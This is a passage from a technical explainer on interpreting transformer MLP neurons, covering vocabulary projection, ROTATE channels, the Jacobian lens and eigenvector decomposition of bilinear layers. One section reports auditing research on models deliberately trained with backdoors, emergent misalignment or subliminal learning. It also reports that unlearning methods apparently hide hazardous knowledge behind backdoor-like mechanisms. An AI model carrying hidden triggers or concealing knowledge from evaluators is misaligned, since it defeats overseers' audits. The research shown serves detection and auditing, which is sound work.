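Gerstner and Schütze did not choose their case studies to be representative. They picked one neuron per class from the prediction and suppression neurons, two groups defined in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that strongly raise or lower the scores of a small set of tokens and barely affect the rest. For most classes they took the neuron with the most sharply concentrated effect, and all six are in the last four of OLMo-7B's 32 layers. Such neurons may be unusual. In Oh and colleagues' largest GELU models, only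 about one neuron in twelve clearly moved the next-token scores when it activated, and most of the others acted through later layers. Five in six of the neurons that clearly moved the scores were in the last quarter of the layers. The case studies are therefore little help in understanding the conditional enrichment neurons of layers 7 to 11, the largest group that the method found.

### Later work on the two main types

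Dam and Gopalakrishnan take the terms "strengthening" and "weakening" for aligned and opposed neurons from *Weakening neurons* (2026), a newer paper by Gerstner, Schütze and two colleagues. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, *Weakening neurons* found that weakening neurons have a strong effect when their gate readings are negative. Oh and colleagues note that the paper compares real neurons with mismatched pairs, which combine one neuron's up vector with another's down vector. These pairs provide a baseline for the cosine, which a fixed threshold of 0.5 does not.

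Oh and colleagues used the same idea to test whether training creates the relationship between reading and writing vectors. They shuffled a layer's down vectors among its neurons and measured how symmetric the layer's response to small changes was. In every trained model, the real pairing gave a more symmetric response than any of 999 shuffled ones. Before training, the real pairing's response was no different from those of the shuffled pairings.

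They also shuffled the down vectors partway through training, then continued training. Each neuron's down vector turned back towards the one paired with the same reading vector in an unshuffled copy of the model, while the reading vectors barely moved. When the shuffle came earlier in training, the loss recovered completely, even though the down vectors reached a cosine of only about 0.5 with the originals. A model can therefore perform equally well with a different pairing, so a neuron's exact cosine probably isn't essential to what the layer does.

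In the GELU models, a layer's strongest pairs took on opposite directions within the first few percent of training, while the link between them was still a small fraction of its final strength. This didn't happen when Oh and colleagues trained on the same tokens in random order. In OLMo-1B, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the damping came first from open-gate neurons with opposed vectors and only later from closed-gate neurons with aligned ones. In every gated training run they followed, up and down vectors became more aligned as the damping grew, so the dominance of strengthening neurons in finished models builds up over training.

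Neurons can also be sorted by the down vector alone. In *The Role of Outgoing Connection Heterogeneity in Feedforward Layers*, Stahlberg and Kumar (2025) measured how evenly a neuron's outgoing weights are spread. They found that neurons with a few strong connections and many weak ones matter more to a model's performance than neurons with uniform connections, and they designed a fine-tuning loss that makes the connections more uneven. Their measure of evenness ignores what the neuron reads, so an enrichment neuron and a depletion neuron with the same down vector get the same score.

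## Can a neuron's weights be translated into words?

Comparing a neuron's three vectors can show that it strengthens a direction it reads, but not what that direction means. The most common way to find out is vocabulary projection, which takes the dot product of a weight vector with every token's row of the unembedding and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. The logit lens applies the same operation to the residual stream partway through the model.

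Suppose the toy neuron's model has a vocabulary of three tokens, whose unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "cat", (0.9, 0.3) for "dog" and (−0.5, 0.5) for "the". If the down vector is (1, 0.2), the projection gives 1 for "cat", 0.96 for "dog" and −0.4 for "the". On the input (2, 3) the activation is 5.28, so the neuron adds 5.28, 5.07 and −2.11 to the three scores, ignoring later layers and the final rescaling. On (2, −3) the activation is −5.28, so the neuron lowers the scores for "cat" and "dog" and raises the score for "the" by 2.11. Both ends of the ranked token list therefore matter, because positive activations promote the tokens at the top and negative activations promote those at the bottom.

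### Why late down vectors are the easiest to read

The projection of a down vector is part of the model's own computation, because the neuron adds $a\,w_d$ to the stream and the unembedding is linear. The neuron's direct effect on the scores is therefore $a$ times the projected list. In the last layer, this is the neuron's whole effect, apart from the final rescaling. In earlier layers, the neuron's output can also change what later layers compute. The projection leaves out these indirect effects, including the damping by the next MLP layer that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured.

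Projecting a gate or up vector means something different, since the neuron never writes these vectors to the stream. Each token's score is the dot product the neuron would compute if the stream consisted of that token's unembedding row. These scores are informative in late layers, where the stream already points towards candidates for the next token. In the first layers, the stream is still close to the embedding of the current token. Some models, including Gemma 2, use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, so the token lists can make sense in early layers too. In Llama-3.1-8B the two matrices are separate, and an early gate vector's list may have little to do with what the neuron detects.

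### Splitting one vector into several word lists

A word list can also be a jumble of unrelated tokens. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, introduced a method called ROTATE that splits a weight vector into several directions with cleaner lists. It searches for directions whose scores have high kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values:

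$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\left(\frac{z_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 20 tokens out of 100,000 score 20 standard deviations above the rest, the kurtosis rises to about 30.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested this signal on "concept vectors", which are down vectors in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that other researchers had tied to single concepts. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. In OLMo-2-7B, kurtosis rose sharply early in training and was highest in the middle and final layers by the end.

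ROTATE works on one weight vector $w$ at a time:

1. Draw a random vector $h$ and reflect $w$ in the plane perpendicular to it. The reflected vector is $v = w - 2\,\frac{h\cdot w}{h\cdot h}\,h$, which has the same length as $w$.
2. Project $v$ onto the vocabulary to get the scores $z$, and compute the loss $-\lambda\log(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(z)) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$. The first term rewards a list dominated by a few tokens, and the rest penalizes $v$ for turning away from $w$.
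3. Adjust $h$ by gradient descent until the loss stops falling. The resulting $v$ is a "vocabulary channel".
4. Mask the tokens whose scores lie more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, then start again. Without the mask, repeated runs find the same channel.

A single reflection can send $w$ to any vector of the same length, so only the cosine term keeps a channel related to its neuron. The method also masks "glitch tokens", which barely occurred in training, because the search would otherwise favor their extreme vectors.

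Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 rounds on each weight vector. Together, the resulting channels reproduced the original vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Part of that agreement is expected, because the loss pulls every channel towards $w$. The number of rounds is a setting, so it isn't evidence that a neuron has 50 meanings.

### Do the channels match what neurons do?

The tests covered 100 random neurons in each of layers 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layers 4 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it. For the reading side, Avrahamy and colleagues split only the gate vector, because the gate's output is mostly positive and therefore easier to analyse. Most gates are closed on any given token, so "mostly positive" is best read as describing strong gate outputs, which are always positive.

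A language model wrote a description of each channel from its top 50 tokens and from texts that activated the neuron. This labeling step used data, although finding the channels requires none. In the first test, a language model used the description to write 40 texts that should activate the neuron and 40 that should not. A channel passed if the first group activated the neuron significantly more than the second. In the second test, a judge model saw a text that strongly activated the neuron and chose the best explanation from five descriptions, four of them from other neurons.

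The table compares the channels with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few learned directions at a time. It shows only the better of two SAE baselines.

| Model and layer | Passed first test: channels | SAE features | Chance baseline | Matched by judge: channels | SAE features | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
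| Llama, 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% | 20% |
| Llama, 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% | 20% |
| Gemma, 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% | 20% |
| Gemma, 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% | 20% |

The channels beat the SAE features everywhere, but more than half of Gemma's channels failed the first test. The plain word list did much worse. On Gemma, Avrahamy and colleagues repeatedly took the top tokens of the original projection and masked them, without any rotation, and the result was at or below chance.

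When the gate channel that best matched an input was removed from the weights, the neuron's activation on that input fell to nearly zero, whereas removing another channel left it almost unchanged. Some drop was guaranteed because the matching channel is by definition the one most aligned with the input, but the drop did not have to be nearly complete.

To get the model to put a down vector's content into words, researchers inserted the vector into a prompt of repeated pairs, such as "cat → cat". Removing a channel made its top tokens 87% to 90% rarer in the model's answers, while removing a different channel made those tokens 14% to 24% more common on average, with wide variation.

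To describe whole neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues took 25 channels from each of the two reading vectors, gate and up, and sorted the up channels by whether the extreme scores in their lists were positive or negative. They combined each group with all the gate channels to produce one description of the neuron's positive activations and one of its negative activations. These descriptions match the two poles when the gate is open, but there is no separate description for double-negative activations, which were the clearest case in the "again" neuron.

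A judge model compared these descriptions with published ones that a more elaborate pipeline generated from each neuron's top-activating texts. On 150 Llama neurons, the channel descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons on activations ranked 100th to 500th. On the top 100, they roughly tied with a simpler baseline that combined top texts with the plain word lists of the gate and up vectors. The channels therefore help most with moderate activations, which a list of top texts doesn't cover.

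### Correcting for the layers in between

ROTATE still projects through the unembedding as if no layers came in between. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a correction called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one vector change another. For each layer $\ell$, the lens uses

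$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $h_{\mathrm{final},t'}$ is the final stream at the same or a later position. The average runs over positions and a thousand prompts. Applied to a down vector, the lens ranks tokens by $W_U J_\ell\, w_d$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding. The ordinary projection is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged.

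In the toy model, suppose the later layers on average shrink the first coordinate to a fifth and double the second. The down vector (1, 0.2) then becomes (0.2, 0.4), and the scores become 0.2 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "the". The top word is now "dog", and "the" is now promoted instead of suppressed.

In Anthropic's Claude models, the J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers. They diverge in earlier layers, where the J-lens finds interpretable words that the logit lens misses. In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens is too noisy to read. Part of the noise comes from the averaging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped activations into clusters, fitted a Jacobian to each, and combined the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. Their "J++ lens" is still one matrix per layer, and it showed the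 intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens.

Each of these lenses requires running the model on text, so the result does not come from the weights alone. After this run, the same matrix works for every neuron in a layer, so each neuron takes little compute.

### What neurons write

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship program, used the J-lens to read down vectors and revisited three common objections to studying single neurons. The first is that a neuron often activates on unrelated inputs. The Llama neuron that promotes "John" in two unrelated facts does this, but it contributes the same word both times. Because it promotes "John" by subtracting its down vector, the word belongs at the negative end of that vector's token list, and a reader who looked only at the top tokens would miss it.

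Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of poles have one main function, because it covers only what a neuron writes in a single activation. The finding seems to conflict with ROTATE, which splits each down vector into dozens of channels that all contribute whenever the neuron activates. Both results can be true if most of a neuron's channels are related to one another or too weak to matter, but neither study tests this directly.

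The second objection is that representations change from layer to layer, so a direction in layer 10 might mean something else in layer 20. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The J-lens may still be needed, because Gurnee and colleagues found that abstract concepts in the middle layers give way to the next token in the last few. If the middle layers share one set of directions and the final layers use another, a neuron's output can keep its meaning over most of the model and still need translation before it reaches the unembedding.

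The third objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a reader can still follow how the model recalls it. Arora, Wu and colleagues automate this kind of tracing in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

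### Finding what finetuning changed

Finetuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of data. It keeps the model's layout, so an auditor can compare each neuron directly with the same-numbered neuron in the original model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, made this comparison on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Some had backdoors, which change a model's behavior when a trigger appears. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs.

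The comparison identified neurons responsible for the trained behavior, and Shone and Dunlap used it to build auditing methods that find hidden behaviors from the weights. They concluded that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the initial training on general text. That would make word lists more useful for audits, since auditors could use an existing description of a neuron to guess what a change to it does.

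They also examined models that had undergone unlearning, training meant to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge through backdoor-like mechanisms, so a low score on a test of that knowledge doesn't prove the knowledge is gone.

Neurons were also useful without any comparison. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose them using their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens word lists. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding their down vectors to the stream steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods.

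### What a word list leaves out

A list for the down vector doesn't show when the neuron activates. Lists for the gate and up vectors help, but they don't show how often the stream contains the listed content, or whether ordinary inputs fall above or below zero. The weights of the "again" neuron suggested mostly positive activations, but on real text most were negative.

The list also doesn't show how strongly the neuron acts. If we double the up vector and halve the down vector, the neuron's output stays the same on every input, but the scores in the down vector's list are halved. The size of a score therefore means little unless we know the neuron's typical activations, which we can only get by running the model. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range of values on text.

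The last gap concerns effects that pass through later layers, which are the main effects of most neurons in Oh and colleagues' largest GELU models. The J-lens includes these indirect effects, but only as an average. If a neuron's output raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the average is zero and the word doesn't appear in the list. The lens also treats effects as proportional to the neuron's output, which is most reliable for small outputs. It covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

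Some directions may have no good translation into words. Gurnee and colleagues split Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal vectors for various concepts into a part that a few J-lens directions could express and a remainder. The expressible part accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the variance. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another before it answered. Swapping only the expressible part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The model could still write fluently and parse its input with the expressible part suppressed, so neurons that handle grammar or other routine processing may write mostly to directions that a word list describes poorly.

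## How can a bilinear layer be written as a tensor and split into eigenvectors?

Word lists describe a neuron's weight vectors one at a time, but a layer adds up the outputs of thousands of neurons. In a bilinear layer, we can merge all the neurons into a single tensor that gives the layer's output exactly. We can then split the output along any direction into terms that don't interact. Swish is not a polynomial, so a SwiGLU layer has no such tensor, and the method is at best an approximation for most current models.

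### From three matrices to one array

Let $G$, $U$ and $D$ stand for $W_{gate}$, $W_{up}$ and $W_{down}$. Coordinate $a$ of a bilinear layer's output is

$$y_a = \sum_n D_{an}\Big(\sum_i G_{ni}x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j U_{nj}x_j\Big)$$

The outer sum runs over the neurons, and the two brackets are a neuron's gate and up readings. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$y_a = \sum_{i,j} B_{aij}\,x_i x_j, \qquad B_{aij} = \sum_n D_{an}G_{ni}U_{nj}$$

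A tensor is an array with any number of indices. The interaction tensor has three, so we can picture it as a stack of matrices, one for each output coordinate. The entry $B_{aij}$ is the weight on the product $x_i x_j$ in output coordinate $a$. Sharkey derived the tensor with one matrix per neuron. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, also multiplied in the down matrix, as in the formula above.

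The tensor is much larger than the matrices it comes from. A bilinear layer with the dimensions of a Muse Glimmer layer would have about 399 million weights, but its tensor would have 295 billion entries, so analysts compute only the slices they need.

### Why only the symmetric part matters

The toy neuron has gate vector (1, 0) and up vector (0, 1), so without a gate function its activation is $x_1x_2$. As a matrix, this is

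$$w_g w_u^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & \tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & \tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

We can split any square matrix in this way into a symmetric part, which is unchanged when we swap rows and columns, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign. The layer multiplies the matrix by the same vector $x$ on both sides, so the antisymmetric part always contributes zero. On (2, 3) it gives $\tfrac12 \cdot 6 - \tfrac12 \cdot 6 = 0$. We can therefore replace each slice with its symmetric part:

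$$B_{aij} = \tfrac12\sum_n D_{an}\,(G_{ni}U_{nj} + U_{ni}G_{nj})$$

This formula stays the same if we swap a neuron's gate and up vectors, so in a bilinear layer the two have no separate roles.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that two bilinear layers with different weights compute the same outputs on every input exactly when their symmetric tensors are equal. For example, the next step shows that the toy neuron is equivalent to a pair of neurons that each square a single reading.

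### Splitting one output direction into squares

Let $r$ be a direction in the residual stream that we care about, such as a token's row of the unembedding. The layer's output along $r$ is

$$r\cdot y = x^\top Q\,x, \qquad Q = \sum_a r_a B_a$$

where $B_a$ is the symmetric slice for coordinate $a$. We call $Q$ the interaction matrix for $r$. It has one row and one column for each dimension of the stream, and we can compute it directly from the weights. Each neuron contributes its own small matrix, multiplied by the dot product of $r$ and the neuron's down vector.

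An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. According to the spectral theorem, every real symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ of length 1, with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. In terms of these,

$$r\cdot y = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

The eigenvector form reduces the formula from one term for every pair of coordinates to at most one term per dimension of the residual stream. Each term depends on the input only through its dot product with one eigenvector.

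For the toy neuron, let $r$ have a dot product of 1 with the down vector. The interaction matrix is then

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix}0 & \tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - \tfrac14 = 0$, so they are $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. Multiplying $Q$ by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), so (1, 1) belongs to $+\tfrac12$, and (1, −1) belongs to $-\tfrac12$ in the same way. Dividing both by $\sqrt2$ gives them length 1, and the formula becomes

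$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12\Big(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2 - \tfrac12\Big(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2 = \frac{(x_1+x_2)^2}{4} - \frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{4}$$

| Input $x$ | $(x_1+x_2)^2/4$ | $-(x_1-x_2)^2/4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6.25 | −0.25 | 6 |
| (2, −3) | 0.25 | −6.25 | −6 |
| (−2, −3) | 6.25 | −0.25 | 6 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The last row shows why both terms are needed. The toy neuron acts as an AND, since its output is zero unless both coordinates are nonzero. The positive term alone responds to (4, 0), and the negative term cancels that response, so looking only at the top positive eigenvector would miss the AND.

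Changing the output direction can change the signs of the eigenvalues. With the down vector and the three-word vocabulary from the previous section, the neuron's score was 0.96 for "dog" and −0.4 for "the". For "dog", the eigenvalues are +0.48 for (1, 1) and −0.48 for (1, −1). For "the", they are −0.2 for (1, 1) and +0.2 for (1, −1).

More generally, if a neuron's gate and up vectors have length 1 and cosine $c$, the eigenvectors lie along the sum and difference of the two vectors, with eigenvalues $(1+c)/2$ and $-(1-c)/2$. The "again" neuron has a cosine of 0.72, so a bilinear version of it would have eigenvalues of 0.86 and −0.14 and would behave mostly like the square of the input's dot product with one direction. In a full layer, the matrices of thousands of neurons overlap, so an eigenvector usually mixes the vectors of many neurons.

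### Reading the eigenvalues

An eigenvalue's sign determines whether its term raises or lowers the output along $r$, and its absolute value determines how strong the term can be. Keeping only the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues gives the best approximation of $Q$ with that number of terms.

The eigenvalues also limit the output. For any input $x$ of length $\ell$, the output along $r$ lies between $\ell^2$ times the smallest eigenvalue and $\ell^2$ times the largest. For the input (2, 3), where $\ell^2 = 13$, the limits are ±6.5 and the actual output is 6. RMS normalization makes these limits more useful because it gives every input the same length, apart from the learned factors, which we can fold into the weights. Pearce and colleagues suggest that such limits could eventually support safety guarantees, because they don't depend on a sample of text.

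A term with a large eigenvalue can still contribute little in practice, because it stays close to zero when real inputs have almost no component along its eigenvector.

### What the squares hide

Squaring removes the sign of a reading, so the inputs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) give the same output. The same is true of any input and its negative in a bilinear layer without biases. Flipping the sign of an eigenvector also leaves the output unchanged, so that sign is arbitrary, as it was for an up vector. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss of sign as an advantage when a model stores one concept along both ends of a direction, because a single squared term covers both. If the two ends mean different things, however, the term can't distinguish them.

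A single eigenvector can also respond to more than one input pattern. For the eigenvector (1, −1), the squared dot product with the input is the same for (3, 0) and (0, 3), and zero for (3, 3). Pearce and colleagues compare this to an exclusive or, because the term responds to either part of the eigenvector but not to both together.

The eigenvectors of one interaction matrix are always perpendicular, but a model's features need not be. Suppose a layer's output along $r$ is $(f_1\cdot x)^2 + (f_2\cdot x)^2$, where $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ are the directions of two features. The interaction matrix has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, with eigenvectors along (2, 1) and (1, −2), the directions of the sum and difference of $f_1$ and $f_2$. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues reproduce the output exactly, but neither eigenvector points along a feature.

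The decomposition can also fail to single out particular directions. The eigenvectors are unique, up to sign, when all the eigenvalues differ (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025, *Orthogonal eigenvectors and singular vectors of tensors*). If two eigenvalues are equal, their eigenvectors can be replaced by any perpendicular pair in the same plane. For example, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ equals $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2 + \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$.

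One theoretical argument supports treating the eigenvectors as units. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma et al., 2026) studies an idealized training process that starts from very small weights and moves the interaction matrix towards a fixed target in infinitely small steps. Each of the target's components then changes in strength independently of the others, which suggests that removing one would leave the rest intact. These components are also perpendicular, so the argument doesn't help with features like $f_1$ and $f_2$. Pearce and colleagues expect the problem to be worst when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest searching the tensor for sparse components that need not be perpendicular.

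### When there is no output direction to start from

The method needs a meaningful direction $r$. In a one-layer network, the unembedding supplies it. In a deeper network, Pearce and colleagues used directions from sparse autoencoders, which they had to train on the model's activations.

Higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD) finds output directions from the tensor itself. An ordinary SVD writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each a size multiplied by one output direction and one input direction, with the directions on each side perpendicular. To apply it to a tensor, Pearce and colleagues flatten each slice into one long row, so that the tensor becomes a matrix with a row for every output coordinate and a column for every pair of inputs. The SVD of this matrix gives

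$$B = \sum_k \sigma_k\; r_k \otimes Q_k$$

where $\otimes$ means that each entry of the output direction $r_k$ multiplies the whole interaction matrix $Q_k$. We can then split each $Q_k$ into eigenvectors as before. For a layer that contains only the toy neuron, there is one term. Its output direction is the down vector's direction, and its size is the down vector's length divided by $\sqrt2$.

The flattened matrix for a layer with Muse Glimmer's dimensions would have 44 million columns, but we don't have to build it. The output directions are eigenvectors of a much smaller matrix, $M$, whose entries compare pairs of output coordinates:

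$$M = \tfrac12\, D\,\big[\,GG^\top \odot UU^\top + GU^\top \odot UG^\top\,\big]\,D^\top$$

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the same kind of shortcut to measure how similar two networks are without running either.

HOSVD ranks output directions by the size of their associated weights, which may differ from their importance to later layers. It also forces the output directions to be perpendicular, so the objection about $f_1$ and $f_2$ applies to outputs too.

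### Biases and the residual connection

A bilinear layer without biases contains only products of two inputs. Adding a constant to each reading gives

$$(w_g\cdot x + b)(w_u\cdot x + c) = (w_g\cdot x)(w_u\cdot x) + c\,(w_g\cdot x) + b\,(w_u\cdot x) + bc$$

The result has a quadratic part, two linear terms and a constant. We can keep all of these in one matrix by adding a coordinate to the input that always equals 1. Multiplying this coordinate by $x_i$ gives a linear term, and multiplying it by itself gives a constant.

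The residual connection also adds a linear term. After the layer, the stream along $r$ is $r\cdot x + x^\top Q\,x$, if we ignore the rescaling before the layer. Give the toy neuron the down vector (0, 1), which makes it a conditional enrichment neuron, and the second coordinate becomes

$$x_2 + x_1x_2 = (1 + x_1)\,x_2$$

With a gate bias of 1, the toy neuron gives 9 on (2, 3) and 3 on (−2, −3), so the linear term makes the output depend on the input's sign again.

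RMS normalization divides by a number that depends on the input, so the output is no longer a polynomial in the input. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoided this in a small language model by rescaling only once, before the unembedding, with a single number computed from the first token.

### Sharkey's case for bilinear layers

Sharkey's 2023 note argues that bilinear layers are easier to understand than ordinary MLPs because their nonlinearity has a simple form. Suppose the input is a sum of features, $x = \sum_i c_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is a feature's direction and $c_i$ its strength. Then

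$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\; d_i^\top Q\, d_j$$

With 50 active features, this is a sum of 1,275 terms, one for each feature alone and one for each pair, and we can study each term separately. In a ReLU neuron, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, because together they determine whether the neuron's input is above zero. Sharkey calls the bilinear case "additively pairwise" and the ReLU case "fully nonlinear".

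Sharkey also hoped that this would help with understanding networks that may represent far more features than they have neurons, possibly too many to list. If a layer builds its features from a smaller set of parts by a rule we can read, we could learn the rule instead of listing the features. Sharkey presented this as speculation and left testing it to later work.

The more concrete part of the argument concerns the mathematics of transformer circuits. Elhage and colleagues had multiplied out small transformers into separate paths from the input tokens to the output scores, but only for models without MLP layers, because an activation function blocks the expansion. Sharkey extended it to a one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP. The MLP reads the current token's embedding $e$ plus the output $o_h$ of each attention head, one of the parallel units of an attention layer, so

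$$x^\top Q\,x = e^\top Q\,e + 2\sum_h e^\top Q\,o_h + \sum_{h,h'} o_h^\top Q\,o_{h'}$$

The three parts are the current token's interaction with itself, its interactions with what heads brought from other tokens, and the interactions between heads. If $r$ is a token's unembedding row, each part adds directly to that token's score. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) read such terms from a one-layer model trained on children's stories. One head's strongest terms combined an earlier word such as "say" with a comma or colon to predict a quotation mark.

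The expansion treats the attention pattern, which determines how much each head takes from each token, as fixed. But the pattern depends on the input through a softmax, which is not a polynomial. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* explains that turning a whole transformer into a tensor requires replacing the softmax too. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the product of two linear attention patterns instead, which makes an attention layer a polynomial of degree 5.

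### Why depth makes the tensor too large

The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of input factors in any of its terms. A bilinear layer has degree 2. If a second bilinear layer reads the output of the first, it multiplies two quadratics and produces degree 4. In general, $L$ layers give degree $2^L$, as *Π-nets* (2020) states for stacked second-order polynomials. With biases or residual connections, lower degrees appear as well. For example, a second-layer neuron that squares the toy model's new second coordinate computes

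$$(x_2 + x_1x_2)^2 = x_2^2 + 2x_1x_2^2 + x_1^2x_2^2$$

which has terms of degree 2, 3 and 4.

A polynomial of degree $n$ needs a tensor with $n$ input indices. For a residual stream of 512 dimensions plus the constant, two layers give degree 4 and need $513^4$, or about 69 billion, entries for each output coordinate. Three layers give degree 8 and need about $5\times10^{21}$. Symmetry helps little, since it reduces the three-layer count by a factor of at most 40,320. A 32-layer stack would have a degree of about 4.3 billion. The weights of the separate layers define the same function, and their number grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

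In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues therefore applied the eigendecomposition layer by layer, starting from the output. Each eigenvector of the last layer becomes the output direction $r$ for the layer below, which has its own eigenvectors for that direction. The resulting tree of nested squares is still exact, but it grows quickly. With 300 dimensions, each output has 300 eigenvectors in the second layer and up to 90,000 in the first, and a third layer would raise the maximum to 27 million. They don't expect the tree to be practical for large models.

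Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, look for the important directions at each connection between layers instead:

1. Working up from the input, they rewrite each layer in terms of perpendicular components of length 1 and pass the remaining factors to the next layer. The network's outputs don't change.
2. Working back from the output, they compute a matrix for each connection that measures how much every direction there contributes to the whole network's tensor, and take its eigenvectors.
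3. They drop the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

The procedure never writes out the full tensor. In a three-layer image classifier, it found a compact structure that a separate SVD of each layer had missed. Its running time grows linearly with depth but with the fourth power of layer width. Its memory use grows with the third power of width, which Dooms and colleagues identify as the main obstacle for wide models. For a stream as wide as Muse Glimmer's, it would again have to store about 295 billion numbers.

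## What have experiments on bilinear models found?

Any bilinear layer can be decomposed exactly into eigenvectors, but the eigenvectors may not be interpretable, and it may take many of them to account for most of what the layer does. Researchers have investigated both questions in models they trained with bilinear layers from the start.

### Do bilinear layers make models worse?

These results matter more if bilinear models perform well. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and varied the gate function. The table shows each model's final loss (lower is better).

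| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal passes over the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

When trained on the same amount of data, the bilinear model gave the correct next token about 1.6% less probability than the SwiGLU model. The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes over the data. The gap almost disappeared when both models trained for the same amount of time, although better-optimized code for the gated layers could widen it again.

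Logan Riggs ran a larger test in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, training four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text. Each model had either a SwiGLU or a bilinear MLP, and either ordinary softmax attention or bilinear attention, which multiplies two linear attention patterns. Riggs measured how much data each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Replacing the SwiGLU MLP with a bilinear one made almost no difference, and the model with both replacements needed about 4% more data.

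Bilinear attention also added 10% more parameters, and Riggs assumed that both kinds of attention ran equally fast, because only the softmax version had optimized code. Riggs therefore estimates that bilinear attention is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better. At a smaller size, the polynomial versions did much worse, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for softmax models of that size.

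The gap was more consistent on images. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear and ReLU networks on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate at every depth from one to four layers. At four layers, the bilinear network reached 86.5% and the ReLU network 88.0%. The abstract describes the accuracy as equal, which somewhat overstates the bilinear networks' performance.

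### Eigenvectors of image classifiers

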